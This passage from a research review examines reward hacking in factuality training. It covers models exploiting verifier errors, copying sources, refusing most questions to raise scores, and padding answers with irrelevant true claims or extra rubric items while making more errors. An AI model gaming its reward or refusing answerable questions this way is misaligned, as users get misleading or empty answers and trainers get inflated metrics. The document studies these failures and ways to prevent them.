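A support reward also works only if the checker makes few exploitable mistakes. In a controlled experiment, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started with a model that already exploited verifier errors in 56% of its responses. GRPO raised the verifier's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Copying is a milder failure, because the copied sentences are usually true to their source. Human annotators found fewer unsupported sentences after ASC, which is evidence that those models were not mainly exploiting their checker's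 mistakes.

### From general questions to scientific text

Pham and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about misattributed findings, because the models, as instructed, wrote no citation markers. A sentence counted as supported if any of the passages backed it, so a model that credited one paper's result to another would have lost no reward. To penalize this error, a reward for scientific writing would have to depend on whether the cited paper supports each sentence.

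Even then, copying from that paper would be an easy way to pass. Copying whole sentences would probably reduce wrong numbers, because each number would keep its context. But introductions to papers describe other people's results, so a model could copy "Earlier trials found a fall of 5 mmHg" from an introduction and cite that paper, and readers might credit the finding to the wrong trial. Copying without quotation marks is also plagiarism.

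A model could also easily satisfy the checker with sentences that tell the reader almost nothing. Instead of reporting that a low-salt diet lowered blood pressure by a given amount, it could write that "the trial examined the effect of diet on blood pressure", which every support check would accept.

Omissions are harder to measure in science than in the settings where researchers have studied them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) used data from Formula 1 races, where timing records supply a complete list of the relevant facts. Among the leading models, the one with the highest share of supported claims stated only 46% of those facts. Most scientific questions have no such list, so a model that learned to leave out difficult findings could appear to have become more reliable.

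The results also come from small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and each alternative to ASC had only one training run per model. Larger models presumably write more supported sentences of their own, which would narrow the gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ and weaken the incentive to copy. The incentive might not weaken much, though, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every answer in a group scores between 0.98 and 1, the small differences still produce advantages of ordinary size.

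The gap depends on the task as well as the model. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 2.5 percentage points on ClapNQ, where a single passage contains the answer, and 21 points on ELI5, where the model has to write an explanation from passages that often fit the question poorly. With the KL penalty, the two Qwen models also refused more questions on ELI5 and ExpertQA (44% to 76%) than on the other sets (at most 28%). Writing a literature review is more like ELI5, because the author has to combine sources that were not written to answer the question. The incentives to copy and to refuse are therefore likely to be strong there, although nobody has run this experiment on scientific papers.

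## Models trained to raise factual precision or rubric scores

A support check needs a source text, but people often ask chatbots questions without supplying one. To train models on such questions, researchers have tried two automated rewards: *factual precision*, the share of an answer's claims supported by web search results, and a rubric score, which depends on how many checklist items the answer satisfies. Training on precision made claims more accurate but answers less relevant. Answers became more complete when models were trained on rubric scores, but LLM judges rated them as less factually correct.

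### Why irrelevant claims raise precision

To measure factual precision, a language model splits an answer into separate claims, a search engine looks for evidence on each one, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If $F$ of the $T$ claims are supported, precision is $F/T$.

Suppose someone asks whether a low-salt diet lowers blood pressure, and the answer makes five claims, three true and two false. Several changes would raise its precision:

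| Change to the answer | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Correct the two false claims | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Delete the two false claims | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Keep only the safest claim | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Add five true claims about something else | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The added claims could be that table salt is sodium chloride or that the heart has four chambers. Adding $k$ true claims changes precision from $F/T$ to $(F+k)/(T+k)$, which is higher whenever the answer contains a false claim. With 15 additions, the example reaches 90% precision but still contains both false claims.

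Precision also ignores what an answer leaves out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) criticizes claim-checking measures in general for this. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes also rewarding recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes, but most open questions have no list of relevant facts to measure recall against.

### Rewards for precision, relevance and detail

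In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering factual questions from memory. They first had to cut the time needed to check each answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost nothing about him. In the extreme case, a model could achieve high precision by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question.

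Chen and colleagues therefore built a reward with three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu w.$$

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The third is meant to keep answers relevant: $w$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

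The table shows average results on six sets of questions. For the last column, a different judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
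| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues found that rewarding factual precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail raised precision further, but the judge preferred the resulting answers even less often. The answers included general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

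Padding doesn't explain most of the gain in precision, however. It would have left the number of unsupported claims unchanged, and that number fell by more than half. The models' answers became more accurate but less relevant, so one kind of factual error did not replace another.

The relevance reward kept 23.1 of the 24.7 points and raised the share of comparisons won to 54.4%. The increase in wins is not very surprising, because the reward and the final test both use a judge to compare the answer with the original model's. The test used a stronger judge, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned one judge's quirks, but no human checked the claims or the preferences.

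The problem came back when the reward put a heavy weight on detail. Assuming a natural logarithm, doubling the number of supported claims then adds about 0.07 to the reward, not far below the 0.10 for winning the comparison. At the lighter weight, doubling adds only 0.007.

Some of the gain in precision came before reinforcement learning, when Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. This raised precision to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then added 12 percentage points and restored the lost detail. An alternative, direct preference optimization, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but won only 37.8% of comparisons.

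### Five methods on a common benchmark

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-ran five factuality training methods and did not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. The methods were FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO, which is their name for Chen and colleagues' method.

KnowRL shows that a gain in score can be reproducible even when the model gives fewer correct answers. On 500 short factual questions, its released model scored 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for the model it started from, a gain close to the published one. But the score excludes questions that a model declines to answer, and KnowRL's model declined 93% of the 500. Its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

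Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. The table covers the long answers. "Filtered" means that a language model had first removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

| Method | Biographies: precision | Biographies: filtered | General instructions: precision | General instructions: filtered |
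|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method significantly beat the original model overall, and only two individual results did. FAITH's filtered precision on biographies was significantly higher, but its biographies were about three words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. The other exception was FactGRPO's filtered F1 score on biographies, which combines precision with a rough measure of recall,

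$$\text{recall}=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{F}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. FactGRPO scored 0.342, against 0.325 for the original model. The difference is no longer significant if $K$ on biographies is 23 instead of 20, and there is no strong reason to choose either number.

FactGRPO and FAITH also did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points for FactGRPO and about 25 for FAITH.

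These results are weak evidence of what the full FactGRPO method can do. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. The average reward barely rose. They had predicted a gain far below the published one, and in their attempt to reproduce the original test, the gain was 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general instructions. The improvement Chen and colleagues reported is therefore still unconfirmed, but it has not been refuted.

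### Whether training added the irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues' examples show clearly that the precision reward pays for irrelevant claims. When they asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one of their FactGRPO models said that it had no information on Suarez and described what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 for precision. A request for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin produced a short history of the Shaolin Temple, which earned 0.84. The most that either could have lost for irrelevance under the full reward is 0.1. (These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance reward by mistake. A second run with the full reward gave similar results.)

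In 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at least one claim was true but irrelevant. Among the four methods that wrote long answers, this share ranged from 36% to 46%, with FactGRPO at the bottom. Amatya and colleagues' own comparison therefore doesn't support their interpretation of the irrelevant claims as reward hacking.

For these methods, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. It also lowered the original model's precision, by 6.8 and 12.7 points respectively. FactGRPO's precision fell less than the original model's on biographies (4.1 points) and more on general instructions (15.3 points). Irrelevant claims therefore inflate measured precision even without this training, and this short run doesn't show that training made them more common. Chen and colleagues' fully trained models are better evidence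 of that.

The filter also removed too many claims. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, they judged only 55% of the removed claims irrelevant, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper bounds. The annotators confirmed 97% of the automatic "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones, so measured precision is probably too low.

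### Rewards for satisfying a checklist

A rubric avoids the simplest form of this loophole because it lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. For a question about pregnancy, one item might be that the answer "lists at least three symptoms". An LLM judge, here called the verifier, decides which items the answer satisfies. If $g_k$ is 1 for a satisfied item and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the item's weight, the reward is

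$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions. They wanted to distinguish a verifier that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that leaves out something important.

Fooling the verifier was a severe problem with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited items early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so fooling the verifier is unlikely to explain most of what happened there.

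The same panel compared the strong-verifier model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the judges preferred the strong-verifier model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The table shows their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the change on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

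| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Items that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that required the verifier to confirm that the answer was correct carried only 3.6%. A model could therefore raise its score a lot by adding material and lose very little if some of it was wrong.

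*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted single medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the same rubric. The scores often stayed the same, in one case despite a hundredfold error in a dose. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when an item named the specific fact at issue, but nobody can write such an item for an error they didn't anticipate.

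*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a rubric reward changed. Naming an extra item from the checklist without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### The closest case to displaced factual errors

Of the experiments on training or repair, Mahmoud and colleagues' comes closest to showing that optimizing against one check increases factual errors elsewhere. They knew exactly what the reward covered, had the same model answer the same questions before and after training, and found that a fault the reward barely covered had become worse. Naboulsi also compared models before and after training but could not observe the reward. Shi et al. measured repaired references only with a lookup. Pham and colleagues'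 support reward mostly led to copying and refusal.

The judges' instructions tied the correctness score to the number of false claims, so the fall of 0.85 does not mean that each statement became less reliable. Under those instructions, an answer with one or two minor errors should get a 5, one with three or four should get a 3, and one with five or more a 1; a long answer with several errors should also score below a short, accurate one.

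If 5% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims would contain one false claim and score 5, while an answer with 60 claims would contain three and score 3. Factual precision is 95% for both answers.

Longer answers may account for much of the increase in false claims, since answers nearly tripled in length during training, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As a model satisfied more of the rubric items that reward inclusion, its answers to the same question contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). The evidence for displacement is therefore reasonably good if one counts errors per answer and weak if one counts them per claim, though someone who reads the whole answer still encounters more false statements.

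### How far the result depends on judges and tasks

All three judges gave lower scores for factual correctness on the medical questions. The drop was 0.55 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 0.88 with GPT-5.4 and 1.11 with Gemini 3 Pro. But the judges followed the same instructions, and nobody had doctors count the false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare the judges with human experts at applying rubrics, and the judges did well, but applying a rubric is easier than finding errors without one.

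HealthBench also showed a drop, though a smaller one (0.42), which makes it less likely that the result depends on one set of questions. Answers there also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length, as expected if length drives the number of errors.

The evidence is less clear for science questions. With the strong verifier, the overall rating fell by only 0.31, and the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons. But a conclusion about science that rests on one LLM judge could easily reverse with another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, whereas on science questions one preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons and the other in 1.2%.

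The same study found that rubric training improved creative and professional writing, so the harm is not universal. In medicine, three repeats of the experiment with a different model, Qwen3-4B, raised the share of rubric points earned from 26.6% to 32.1% but lowered the score on separate criteria written by doctors from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, for instance by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Training the model to write 42% less left that score almost unchanged, at 27.1. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of appropriate advice, though it could still explain the larger number of false claims.

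### Putting correctness into the reward

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model once and did not vary the content of the reward, so they could not show that the rubric caused the decline. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by training the same base model on the same medical questions with several different rewards, all scored by one verifier. They then had GPT-5.4 rate the answers using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions.

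| Reward | Completeness | Factual correctness | Relevance | Characters per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.83 | 4.90 | 5.95 | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric | 5.34 | 3.77 | 4.05 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric with two general items added | 5.64 | 3.76 | 4.57 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Rubric and precision | 5.73 | 4.81 | 5.87 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The ordinary rubric reward again produced longer and less accurate answers. Some ended with a sign-off and then started again. In one physics problem, the model correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as $2\pi$. It then added an unnecessary "verification" step that wrongly claimed the force was conservative. A conservative force would do zero work around the circle.

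Ryu and colleagues added one rubric item requiring every claim to be correct and another requiring every part to be necessary, and factual correctness did not improve. They don't explain why, but a single pass-or-fail item is a weak signal for a long answer. If almost every answer contains some error, almost every answer fails, and GRPO gets no training signal from an item that all the answers fail.

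Their own reward, called FORK, instead judges each sentence. A sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary, and precision is the share of sentences that count. The reward is then a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and the rubric score, which in its simplest form is

$$R=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{rubric score}}{\text{precision}+\text{rubric score}}.$$

An irrelevant true sentence now lowers precision instead of raising it. Repetition doesn't raise the score either, because sentences that address the same rubric item share the credit for it.

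With this reward, factual correctness was 4.81, about a point higher than with the rubric alone, and the answers were also more complete. Because the model, questions and verifier were the same, this is good evidence that the content of the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the decline. It also shows that the decline is largely avoidable, although correctness was still no better than the original model's 4.90.
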